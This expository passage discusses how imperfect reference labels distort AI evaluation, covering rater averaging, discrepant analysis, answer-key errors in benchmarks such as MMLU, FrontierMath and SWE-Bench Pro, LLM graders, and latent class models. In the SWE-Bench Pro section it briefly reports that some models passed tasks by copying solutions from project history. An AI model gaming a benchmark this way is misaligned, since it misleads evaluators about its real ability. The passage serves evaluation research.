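An evaluator who doubts a reference can try to improve it before scoring any model. More raters, discussion among them and audits of the finished labels remove some errors. But these methods tend to miss errors that raters share, and an audit that covers only disputed items also favours the model.

### Averaging raters

Averaging several ratings makes them more reliable because random errors partly cancel. Suppose one clinician's severity ratings have a variance of 100, of which 40 comes from the patients' true scores and 60 is random error. The reliability of a single rating is then 0.40. If five clinicians with independent errors rate each patient, the true-score variance in their average is still 40, but the error variance falls to 60/5, or 12. The reliability of the average is 40/52, or 0.77.

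The Spearman–Brown formula, kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), gives the same result for k = 5 and ρ = 0.40. A perfect model's maximum correlation with the reference is the square root of the reference's reliability, so it rises from 0.63 with one rater to 0.88 with five.

| Raters | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
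| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Most of the gain in reliability comes from the first few raters. Reaching 0.90 would take 14 raters of this quality, but only six if each had a reliability of 0.60, so training the raters may cost less than hiring more.

Averaging cannot remove errors that all the raters have in common, because the formula counts anything they share as true score. Suppose all the clinicians tend to rate articulate patients as less ill, and this habit accounts for 10 of the 40 units of true-score variance. Suppose also that being articulate is unrelated to being ill. A model that measured illness perfectly would correlate with the five-clinician average at √(30/52), or 0.76. A model that also reproduced the clinicians' habit would reach 0.88. With an infinitely large panel, the correlations would be 0.87 and 1.00, so the better model would still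 score lower.

### Votes and discussion

When ratings are categories, a majority vote replaces the average. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three raters is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time.

Those figures assume that every item is equally hard. Voting favors the more common answer even when it is wrong, so on an item where each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

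Extra votes also cost money that could be spent on labeling more items. Telling apart the two models in the earlier example, whose true accuracies differ by five points, took about 1,300 items when labels were right 80% of the time and about 730 when they were right 90% of the time. Three raters per item would raise the labels from 80% to roughly 90% accuracy, but 730 items would then need about 2,200 ratings, compared with 1,300 for single labels. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better should therefore usually buy single labels for more items, but measuring how accurate a model is requires the better labels.

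Adjudication settles disputed items through discussion among the raters or by asking a further expert. In discussion, a rater who has noticed a faint sign can point it out so that the others can look again, whereas in a vote the others would outvote that rater.

The classic comparison of the two methods concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), Krause and colleagues compared the majority vote of ophthalmologists with a consensus that retinal specialists reached by discussion. The majority vote had a sensitivity of 83.8% and a specificity of 98.1% for moderate or worse disease, measured against that consensus. Discrepancies arose most often because the voters had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels.

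If the specialists were right, the vote would have been a poor reference for a good model. If 100 of 1,000 images show moderate or worse disease, the vote labels 84 of them positive, along with about 17 of the other 900. A perfect model would then appear to raise 16 false alarms and miss 17 cases. But the study does not isolate the effect of discussion, because the people who discussed the images were also more specialised than the people who voted. Discussion can also introduce errors when a confident senior member talks colleagues out of correct answers.

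Medical researchers sometimes combine tests instead of opinions. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, by Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, describes using a fixed rule to turn several imperfect results into one diagnosis. In one example, researchers studying trichomoniasis, a parasitic infection, thought that the traditional laboratory culture missed some cases, so they counted patients as infected if either the culture or a microscope examination was positive.

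The choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose two tests with independent errors, each with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, are given to 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the infection.

| Rule for calling someone infected | Infected people found | Healthy people wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| First test positive | 80 | 45 |
| Either test positive | 96 | 88 |
| Both tests positive | 64 | 2 |

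A perfect model would agree with only 96 of the 184 positive labels from the "either" rule, so its measured sensitivity would be 52%. Under the "both" rule, its measured sensitivity would be about 97%, but 36 of its correct positives would be counted as false alarms. Naaktgeboren and colleagues add that a second test helps only if it catches the first one's mistakes. They recommend using tests that examine different biological aspects of the disease and hiding each result from whoever reads the other test.

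Recent studies of AI set their references in different ways. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, a senior psychiatrist settled disagreements between two colleagues, while Tudi and colleagues left out scans on which their radiologists could not reach a confident consensus. Some researchers compare AI with human performance and use no additional reference standard. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) found that this was the case in 29 of 131 studies of approved AI products that analyse eye images.

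### Re-examining only the disagreements

Experts' time is expensive, so researchers often ask them to recheck only the items on which the model and the original reference disagree, a practice called *discrepant analysis*. Naaktgeboren and colleagues strongly discourage it, because rechecking only disagreements can turn a mismatch into a match but never the reverse.

The table shows two invented cases. In both, the model and the reference are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no items, and the experts who re-examine the disagreements are always right.

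| | Errors independent (10 shared) | Half of the errors shared (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Items the model truly gets right | 900 | 900 |
| Matches with the original reference | 820 | 900 |
| Disagreements the experts re-examine | 180 | 100 |
| Matches with the corrected reference | 910 | 950 |

The final score equals the model's true accuracy plus the share of items that both the model and the reference got wrong. If the true accuracy is 90% and the errors are independent, the correction moves the score from 82% to 91%, which is much closer to the truth. If the model and the reference share half their errors, the correction moves the score from 90%, which happened to be correct, to 95%. An evaluator cannot tell from the disagreements alone which case applies.

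Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) used this method to study blood clots in the lungs in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*. They ran a commercial algorithm from Aidoc on CT scans of 3,316 patients at a Dutch hospital and compared its output with the radiologists' original reports. Both found a clot in 633 patients and neither found one in 2,588. Only the 95 scans on which they disagreed went to two further readers, with a third to break ties.

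Those readers concluded that the radiologists had missed 60 clots and reported 9 that were not there, while the AI had missed 23 and wrongly marked 2. (These figures add up to 94, so one scan is unaccounted for.) The AI's sensitivity would have been about 95.2% and its specificity 97.7% against the original reports, compared with 96.8% and 99.9% against the corrected reference. The radiologists' sensitivity was 91.6%.

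The calculation treats all 2,588 patients in the "neither" group as free of clots. If some of them had clots, both the AI and the radiologists had lower sensitivity than the paper reports.

| Clots missed by both | AI's sensitivity | Radiologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| 26 (1% of the scans both called clear) | 93.4% | 88.4% |
| 78 (3%) | 87.3% | 82.6% |

Langius-Wiffen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not recheck the scans on which the AI and the radiologists agreed, and argue that doing so would not have affected the comparison between the two. This is nearly right, because counting clots that both missed would lower both figures but leave the AI ahead. The 96.8% is therefore an upper estimate of the share of clots the AI finds.

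The readers who settled the disagreements could see both the radiologist's report and the AI's output, which could also have affected the comparison. Of the 60 clots the radiologists had supposedly missed, 46 were in the smallest branches of the arteries, where, as the paper notes, readers often disagree and overdiagnosis is common. In doubtful cases, seeing a spot highlighted on the scan could have led the readers to side with the AI.

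If 20 of those 46 were not clots, the AI's lead in sensitivity would shrink from 5.2 points to 2.4. Its false positives would rise from 2 to 22, lowering its specificity to 99.2%, below the radiologists' 99.7%. The paper's finding that the AI was also more specific therefore depends on fewer than two dozen difficult readings.

### Blind review and a sample of agreed items

Better procedures address both weaknesses. Reviewers should not see the model's answer or the original label. They should also get disputed and agreed items mixed in random order, because a reviewer who knows that every item is disputed will expect to find mistakes.

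A random sample of the agreed items is enough, provided each sampled item is weighted by the number of items it represents. In the clot study, the researchers could have sampled 300 of the 2,588 scans that both had called clear and 100 of the 633 that both had called positive. With the 95 disputed scans, the readers would have had 495 scans to examine instead of 3,316.

Each of the 300 clear scans would then stand for 8.6 patients. If the readers found three missed clots among them, the estimate for the whole group would be 26 and the AI's sensitivity would be about 93.4%. But three in 300 is compatible with anything from about 5 to 75 missed clots in the whole group, and so with a sensitivity between 88% and 96%. Even if the readers found none, up to 1% of the clear scans could contain a missed clot, by the rule of thumb that zero cases in n leaves an upper limit of about 3/n.

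### Errors in answer keys

Evaluators usually discover errors in an answer key because good models keep contradicting it, so they recheck only the questions that models "fail".

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, followed the usual procedure and went back to the original exam materials for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, where two corrections can raise a score by as much as 8 points. One of the two questions had listed three kinds of sample in the wrong order. The check would have missed any wrong key that two or more models happened to match.

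MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, makes it possible to estimate how many errors escape in this way, because human experts had already reviewed part of it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* describes the review, in which annotators checked 5,700 questions across all 57 subjects to make a corrected subset called MMLU-Redux. In virology, 57% of the questions they analysed had errors.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study that compared those corrections with the answers of current models. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released the study on December 1, 2026. They put 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of these. Yue and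 Vance found that the key was wrong on 29 of the other 35 and could not settle the remaining six.

The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' answer was right in 61 of them. In one question, an American buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both US net exports and GDP fall. All twelve models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, since the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

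Unanimous opposition was therefore strong evidence that a key was wrong, but it missed many of the wrong keys. The 5,406 questions included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the twelve models unanimously opposed only 34 of them. If unanimity catches 40% of errors across the whole set, the 63 confirmed errors imply a total of about 160, or 3% of the questions.

The errors found through unanimity also matter least for rankings. When all twelve models gave the same right answer, correcting the key adds a point to each of them, so the 61 corrections would raise every model's score by 1.1 percentage points and leave the order unchanged. Correcting the other 51 known errors can help one model and hurt another, because on those questions the models either disagreed with one another or some of them matched the wrong key.

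The automatic warning signs in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) also missed many errors, catching only 22% to 44% of the MMLU questions that experts had marked as flawed, although the test included only nine such questions. Degtiarev and colleagues note that the share of image questions they flagged for human review is similar to the error rate human annotators found in the same benchmark. This similarity is weak support, since the two methods may have flagged different questions.

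### An audit of medical exams

One audit did include undisputed questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions from four benchmarks. They then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, do a blinded audit of the answer keys, with a second review of each question it flagged.

| Questions audited | Number | Flags that survived the second review | Key simply wrong |
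|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 18 |
| Leading four models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 4 |
| Answered correctly by all twelve (sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the remaining flags were for questions that were ambiguous or had another defensible answer. Some came from PubMedQA, where the task is to decide whether a study's abstract supports a claim. The answer sometimes depends on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe".

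Removing all 125 flagged questions raised the models' scores by two to three points and left their order essentially unchanged. Removing the 65 questions that every model missed raised every score by the same factor, so it could not change the order. Removing the other 60 could have changed it, and Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier research in which a few percent more label errors reversed the ranking of two models.

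The 60 agreed questions show that the auditor did not flag questions indiscriminately, but they are weaker evidence that the keys are correct. With no errors in a sample of 60, up to 5% (about 70) of the 1,448 questions that all twelve models answered "correctly" could still have a wrong key. More than 1,000 questions fell into none of the three groups, so the audit did not cover them.

The choice of auditor is a bigger limitation. On 45 of the questions that every model missed, Claude gave the same answer as most of the models. The key may have been wrong, or Claude may have made the same mistake as the other models, since models from different companies often do. Nananukul and Kejriwal present the flags as a list for clinicians to review, and no clinician has yet settled them.

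### FrontierMath

Some benchmarks have far more errors than MMLU. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research group Epoch AI. Its errors first came to light in individual problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the evaluators found faults in two problems while testing OpenAI's models, and credited the models that should have passed. Two versions of GPT-5.2 gained two problems each, and three other models gained one each. Each correction was worth about two percentage points on the 48-problem set, so the corrections changed the gaps between models.

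In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the new version and the rankings were similar. The leader at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, solved 87% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 88% in Tier 4, the hardest group. In the old Tiers 1–3, 128 of 300 problems had errors. If all of those errors had made the official answer unreachable, a perfect model could have scored no more than 57%. The old scores would have suggested that the models were limited by their mathematical ability, when errors in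 the answer key were part of the cause.

We would expect similar rankings if the errors were spread fairly evenly over problems that strong and weak models could solve. But the errors still matter, because anyone who used the old scores to judge how close AI was to research-level mathematics would have underestimated it.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Coding benchmarks usually have tests instead of an answer key. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model receives a real software project and a description of a new feature, and must write code that passes tests it has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

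OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. In the first review, 200 tasks were judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

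Many of the faults make correct code fail. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and some instructions point towards the wrong behaviour. But other tests check too little, so incomplete code passes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. These weak tests raise scores, so the audit does not simply show that the models are better than their scores suggest.

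The engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks. Nobody reviewed the other 445, so the audit cannot show how many of those are broken. It also included no sound tasks to measure how often the engineers raised false alarms. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole benchmark, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's figures also count tasks whose main fault is a weak test, which are broken but solvable. Without those tasks, its figures fall to 23% and 25%, close to the top of the post's range.

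This makes the top score suspicious. If about 24% of the tasks reject correct solutions, a model that solved everything else should pass about 76%, yet the best models passed 80.3%. They may have inferred some of the hidden requirements from the style of the surrounding code, or they may have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Tasks that demand unstated details favour a model that copies over one that solves the problem, which could change the ranking. OpenAI did not publish scores on the sound tasks alone, so the size of that effect is unknown.

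### When the grader is at fault

A score can be wrong even when the answer key is right, because errors can occur in matching the model's answer to the key. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark whose grading program had "$5" as the correct answer and rejected both "5 dollars" and "$5.00".

Many evaluators now grade with a language model, which handles differences in format but makes errors of its own. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, studied these errors on Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad problems. They first cleaned the collection by hand and set aside 247 problems that did not suit automatic grading. Five leading models answered the remaining 4,181. Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original grader, and GPT-5 mini then each compared every answer with the official one.

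Switching the grader from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini changed both the scores and the ranking, moving Gemini 3 Pro into first place. The effect was largest on the hardest problems, where Omni-Judge marked Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did but marked GPT-5 about 2 points higher. Omni-Judge penalised some models much more than others, whereas random mistakes at the same rate for every model would mostly have shrunk the gaps between them.

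Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed, to find out which grader was right. In 14 cases, the problem or the official answer was at fault. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one case, GPT-5 had only left a fraction in a different form.

GPT-5 mini was the better grader overall, but not on every item. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The official answer listed four pairs, but there are others, such as 9 and 2, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete solution. Omni-Judge marked it right, but GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to treat the official answer as correct, marked it wrong. A more capable grader that follows such instructions will reproduce more of the answer key's errors.

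Comparing two graders is a form of discrepant analysis, since it cannot reveal answers that both graded incorrectly. Ballon and colleagues found some of these errors by reading the problems they had set aside. Several problems referred to a figure missing from the data. When a model correctly replied that it could not solve the problem without the figure, both graders marked the reply as incorrect. Other problems asked for an estimate, with points given for close answers. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's rules, but it scored zero because it did not equal the official answer.

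## Estimating accuracy when no rater is trusted

Adjudication and audits need someone whose judgment is better than the original labels, and often nobody qualifies. If an evaluator knows the reference's error rates, simple algebra can correct the AI's score, as Omurtag and Fenton show for medical tests in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (2012). If the error rates are unknown, the evaluator can use a *latent class model*, which treats the AI as another fallible rater and estimates each rater's error rates, along with the hidden true labels, from the pattern of answers.

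### The algorithm of Dawid and Skene

The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the correct entry. It has four steps:

1. Guess each item's true label, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each rater gives each answer to items of each true class.
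3. Use these error rates to calculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the probabilities in place of the guesses until the numbers settle.

In the invented example below, two clinicians and an AI judge whether each of 20 patients is depressed.

| Clinician A | Clinician B | AI | Patients | Majority vote | Probability of depression after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
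| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | Yes | 0.99 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3 | Yes | 0.97 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes | 0.70 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | Yes | 0.70 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | No | 0.30 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | No | 3 | No | 0.03 |
| No | No | No | 5 | No | 0.01 |

The majority vote labels ten of the twenty patients as depressed and ten as not depressed. Clinician A and the AI each match it on nine patients in each group, so the first estimate of each one's error rate is 0.10. Clinician B matches it on seven in each group, which gives a first estimate of 0.30.

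Only clinician A calls the patient in the third row healthy. If the patient is depressed, A is wrong and the other two are right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.063. If the patient is healthy, A is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.027. The first guess is that half of the patients are depressed, so the two possibilities start out equally likely. The probability of depression is therefore 0.063 / (0.063 + 0.027), or 0.70.

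Further rounds lower clinician B's estimated accuracy from 0.70 to 0.63, while A and the AI settle at 0.89. B's first figure was too high because B's own vote had helped to set the majority label. This is the circularity that Joslyn and colleagues criticised in the veterinary study, and the repeated rounds correct for it. The AI matched clinician A on 80% of the patients and clinician B on 60%, so scoring it against either one would have made it look less accurate than the model's estimate of 89%. (Twenty patients are far too few for a reliable estimate in practice.)

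Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that with small samples the algorithm often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1. If clinician A happened to miss no depressed patients, the algorithm would treat anyone A called healthy as certainly healthy, whatever the other raters said. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption about each rater, roughly equivalent to eight earlier ratings for each true class, 60% of them correct.

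### Counting equations and unknowns

It may seem surprising that agreement alone can reveal accuracy. The reason is easiest to see when each rater is equally accurate on positive and negative items. Two raters with accuracies q₁ and q₂ and independent errors then satisfy

2 × agreement − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

In the example, this quantity is 0.6 for the AI and clinician A, 0.2 for the AI and clinician B, and 0.2 for the two clinicians. Multiplying the AI's two values and dividing by the clinicians' value gives (2q − 1)² = 0.6 for the AI, so q is 0.89. With only one clinician, there would be one equation and two unknown accuracies.

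Raters can have different error rates on positive and negative items. Three raters who answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of those patterns add up to 1, so seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence (the share of items that are truly positive) and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.

| Design | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
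|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Three raters, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four raters, one population | 15 | 9 |
| Two raters, two populations | 6 | 6 |

The last design, from *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980), needs only two raters if they judge two populations with different prevalence and each rater's error rates are the same in both. The unknowns are two prevalences and four error rates. Hui and Walter also noted that computer diagnosis looks worse than it is when evaluators take a physician's diagnosis as correct.

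Hui and Walter applied their model to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. In the school district, the Tine test was positive for 14 of the 18 people with a positive Mantoux result, a sensitivity of 78% if the Mantoux test is the reference. Hui and Walter estimated the Tine test's sensitivity at 97%. They also estimated that the Mantoux test was falsely positive in 0.7% of healthy people, or three or four in this group, which would account for nearly all of the four cases the Tine test appeared to miss. In 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, compared with the model's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%.

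*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) describes a trial of the same design on machine classifiers, using breast-tumour data with known answers. One classifier's estimated error rates were 0.101 and 0.453, close to the actual 0.132 and 0.451. The prevalence estimates were less accurate, at 82% and 4% for populations where the true figures were 64% and 12%.

The assumption of equal error rates can easily fail for AI judges. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so rates measured on one AI agent's records may not apply to another's. This would be a problem for an evaluator who used the work of two agents as the two populations.

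Even with enough frequencies, the solution is not unique, because every solution has a mirror image that fits the data equally well. In the mirror image, all the true labels are reversed, and a rater who was right 90% of the time is right only 10% of the time. Hui and Walter choose between the two by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the Dawid–Skene model to AI judges, chooses the solution that agrees more with the majority vote. This would be the wrong solution if most judges were usually wrong.

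### Raters who err together

All of these calculations assume *conditional independence*, meaning that among items with the same true label, one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely. When this assumption fails, the model treats agreement on shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

Suppose half of a large set of items are truly positive. Clinician A and an AI are each right 80% of the time, but they are both wrong on 12% of the items, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Clinician B is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of theirs. A and the AI agree on 84% of the items, and each agrees with B on 74%. The formula above gives the following estimates from those figures.

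| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 80% | 91% |
| Clinician A | 80% | 91% |
| Clinician B | 90% | 79% |

The best rater now appears to be the worst. With three raters, the wrong estimates fit the observed answers perfectly, so more data would not correct them and the evaluator would get no warning. An AI that learned from clinician A's labels, or that saw the same incomplete evidence as A, could easily produce this result.

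The effect on real data can be just as large. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* (Keter, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) covers 4,976 people in rural South Africa who had symptoms or a possibly abnormal chest X-ray. It uses six imperfect indicators: reported symptoms, a radiologist's reading, two versions of an AI program called CAD4TB that reads chest X-rays, a molecular test and a sputum culture. A model that assumed the indicators erred independently put the prevalence of tuberculosis at 18.6%, which the researchers considered unrealistic. Allowing correlated errors among people with tuberculosis did not solve the problem, but also allowing them among people without it lowered the estimate to 1.1%.

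Pneumonia, chronic lung disease and scars from old tuberculosis can all cause a cough and an abnormal X-ray. The radiologist and both versions of CAD4TB may then all mistake these conditions for active tuberculosis. The model assumed that their errors were independent, which left tuberculosis as the only explanation for so much agreement, so it probably counted many people with other lung problems as cases.

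Repeated answers from one language model also tend not to be independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that repeated answers about the same item were strongly correlated for every model and prompt tested. Treating them as independent raters made the estimates biased and overconfident. The paper's remedy is to add one parameter for this correlation.

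### Models that allow for dependence

According to *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, researchers mostly use two kinds of model when raters tend to err on the same items. Fixed-effect models add a term for each pair of raters whose errors may be related. Latent trait models add a hidden characteristic of each item, such as the severity of a patient's illness, which makes several raters more likely to be right or wrong together.

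Models that allow for dependence between raters need more data and more assumptions. Four raters supply 15 independent frequencies, six more than the nine unknowns in a model that assumes independence. Adding a term for each of the six pairs of raters, separately for positive and negative items, raises the number of unknowns to 21, which is more than the frequencies can determine. The evaluator therefore has to decide which pairs matter. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends basing that choice on knowledge of how the tests work. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records*, for instance, allowed for dependence between an algorithm that used diagnostic codes and one that used radiology. Latent trait models need fewer terms, but Keter and colleagues caution that the data may be unable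 to confirm the models' assumptions about how the hidden characteristic affects each test.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without an assumption about dependence, the answers of a panel of language models are compatible with any prevalence from 0% to 100%. For example, the panel might answer the same way for toxic and harmless comments, so its answers would look the same whatever the proportion of toxic comments. This remains possible even if the evaluator assumes that toxic comments get at least as many "toxic" verdicts as harmless ones.

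Outside evidence, such as a sample with trusted labels, can put an upper limit on the share of comments that are toxic, even when the models' errors are related. Suppose the sample shows that one model catches at least 80% of toxic comments. If that model flags 30% of all comments, at most 37.5% can be toxic (0.30 / 0.80). A modest set of trusted labels can therefore be more useful than a larger panel of models.

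### STABLEVAL

So far the AI has been one of the raters. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses the same kind of model when people rate the AI's work. Each item is an AI system's response, and its hidden label is "incorrect", "partly correct" or "correct". The method estimates each rater's error pattern as Dawid and Skene did, with weak starting assumptions to stabilise the estimates. It then gives each response its expected credit. A response with a 70% chance of being correct and a 30% chance of being incorrect gets 0.7 points. It would get 1 point if it were simply assigned its most likely label. A system's score is the average over its responses.

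Bonagiri and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true scores. The table gives the mean squared error (in thousandths) of the systems' scores; lower is better. The Dawid–Skene column uses labels rounded to the most likely class.

| Simulated condition | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 labels per item | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| 5 labels per item | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
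| 9 labels per item | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 40% adversarial raters | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |

Modelling the raters helped most when many of them were adversarial. Dawid–Skene had the lowest error in every condition. With three labels per item, STABLEVAL did worse than majority vote, although the paper says it consistently did better. Bonagiri and colleagues say they aim for stable rankings more than accurate scores. But in the simulations, STABLEVAL and Dawid–Skene produced about equally stable rankings, and those from majority vote were only slightly less stable (0.991, 0.991 and 0.988 with five labels per item, where 1 is perfect).

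STABLEVAL's clearest advantage appeared on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons between chatbots' answers. It contained 960 responses from six chatbots, with about seven judgments each, and pairs of annotators agreed only 53% of the time. When the researchers recalculated the rankings from random subsets of the annotators, the standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.259 under majority vote, 0.223 under Dawid–Skene and 0.197 under STABLEVAL. The three methods ranked the chatbots in the same order when all the annotators were included.

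The chatbot Vicuna's score rose from 0.48 under majority vote to 0.62 under STABLEVAL, and Alpaca's rose from 0.15 to 0.29. Dawid–Skene gave nearly the same scores as STABLEVAL, so the increases came mainly from modelling the raters rather than from partial credit. Nobody knows the true scores, so the data cannot show which figures are better.

The model may also fit these data poorly. Annotators had compared pairs of answers, and the researchers converted wins, ties and losses into "correct", "partly correct" and "incorrect". An answer can beat a weak opponent and lose to a strong one without either annotator making a mistake, but the model would count the difference as rater error.

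Two of the other three data sets compared only two systems, and all the methods ranked those the same way every time. On the third, a set of 39 medical summaries with two annotators, STABLEVAL's rankings were the least stable (0.587, against 0.503 for both alternatives). Two annotators provide very little evidence about who is reliable, so the simpler methods seem safer for a small panel.

### Harsh and lenient raters

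Sorting responses into a few classes is a poor fit when quality varies continuously. *AGORA* (2026), on combining the ratings of AI judges, shows that in this case the Dawid–Skene model loses some accuracy that no amount of extra data restores. Psychometricians have long used another kind of model for essay marks and similar ratings, in which each rater has a level of severity. The version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied to machine-written summaries is the many-facet Rasch model:

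log(probability of mark k / probability of mark k − 1) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion (such as coherence), ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is that rater's threshold for mark k. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale has extreme thresholds for the highest and lowest marks.

Suppose θ − δ − τ is 1 for the step from 6 to 7. If a rater of average severity (ρ = 0) gives one of those two marks, it is a 7 about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater with a severity of 1 (ρ = 1). The model uses differences like this to estimate how harsh each rater is, and then adjusts the summaries' quality scores.

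This works only if the raters' assignments overlap. If one rater marked only the first system and another marked only the second, a low average for the second could come from a harsh rater or a bad system, and no calculation could separate the two. In the summary data, many summaries had a single rater, but most raters marked all 19 versions of each article they saw, so the systems had raters in common.

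The adjustment changed the ranking of those systems, but the new ranking is uncertain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to each system because the data could not support a single model with system as an added factor. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so a difference between two systems' adjusted scores may partly reflect different zero points. The researchers call the analysis a proof of concept.

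Like averaging, severity models cannot correct a bias that all the raters share.

### What is the hidden class?

One objection to latent class models is that they find whatever best explains the raters' agreement, which may not be the condition of interest. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, a paper on tests for campylobacter infection, describes the approach as purely statistical because it defines the true condition as two hidden classes. The evaluator then chooses a label for each class.

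Hui and Walter's tuberculosis skin tests are an example. Such tests react to infection with the bacterium, and many infected people never become ill. The hidden class may therefore have been infected people, while a doctor would want to know who had the disease. The check against cultures could not reveal this because it included only confirmed patients, so it could detect missed cases but not false alarms.

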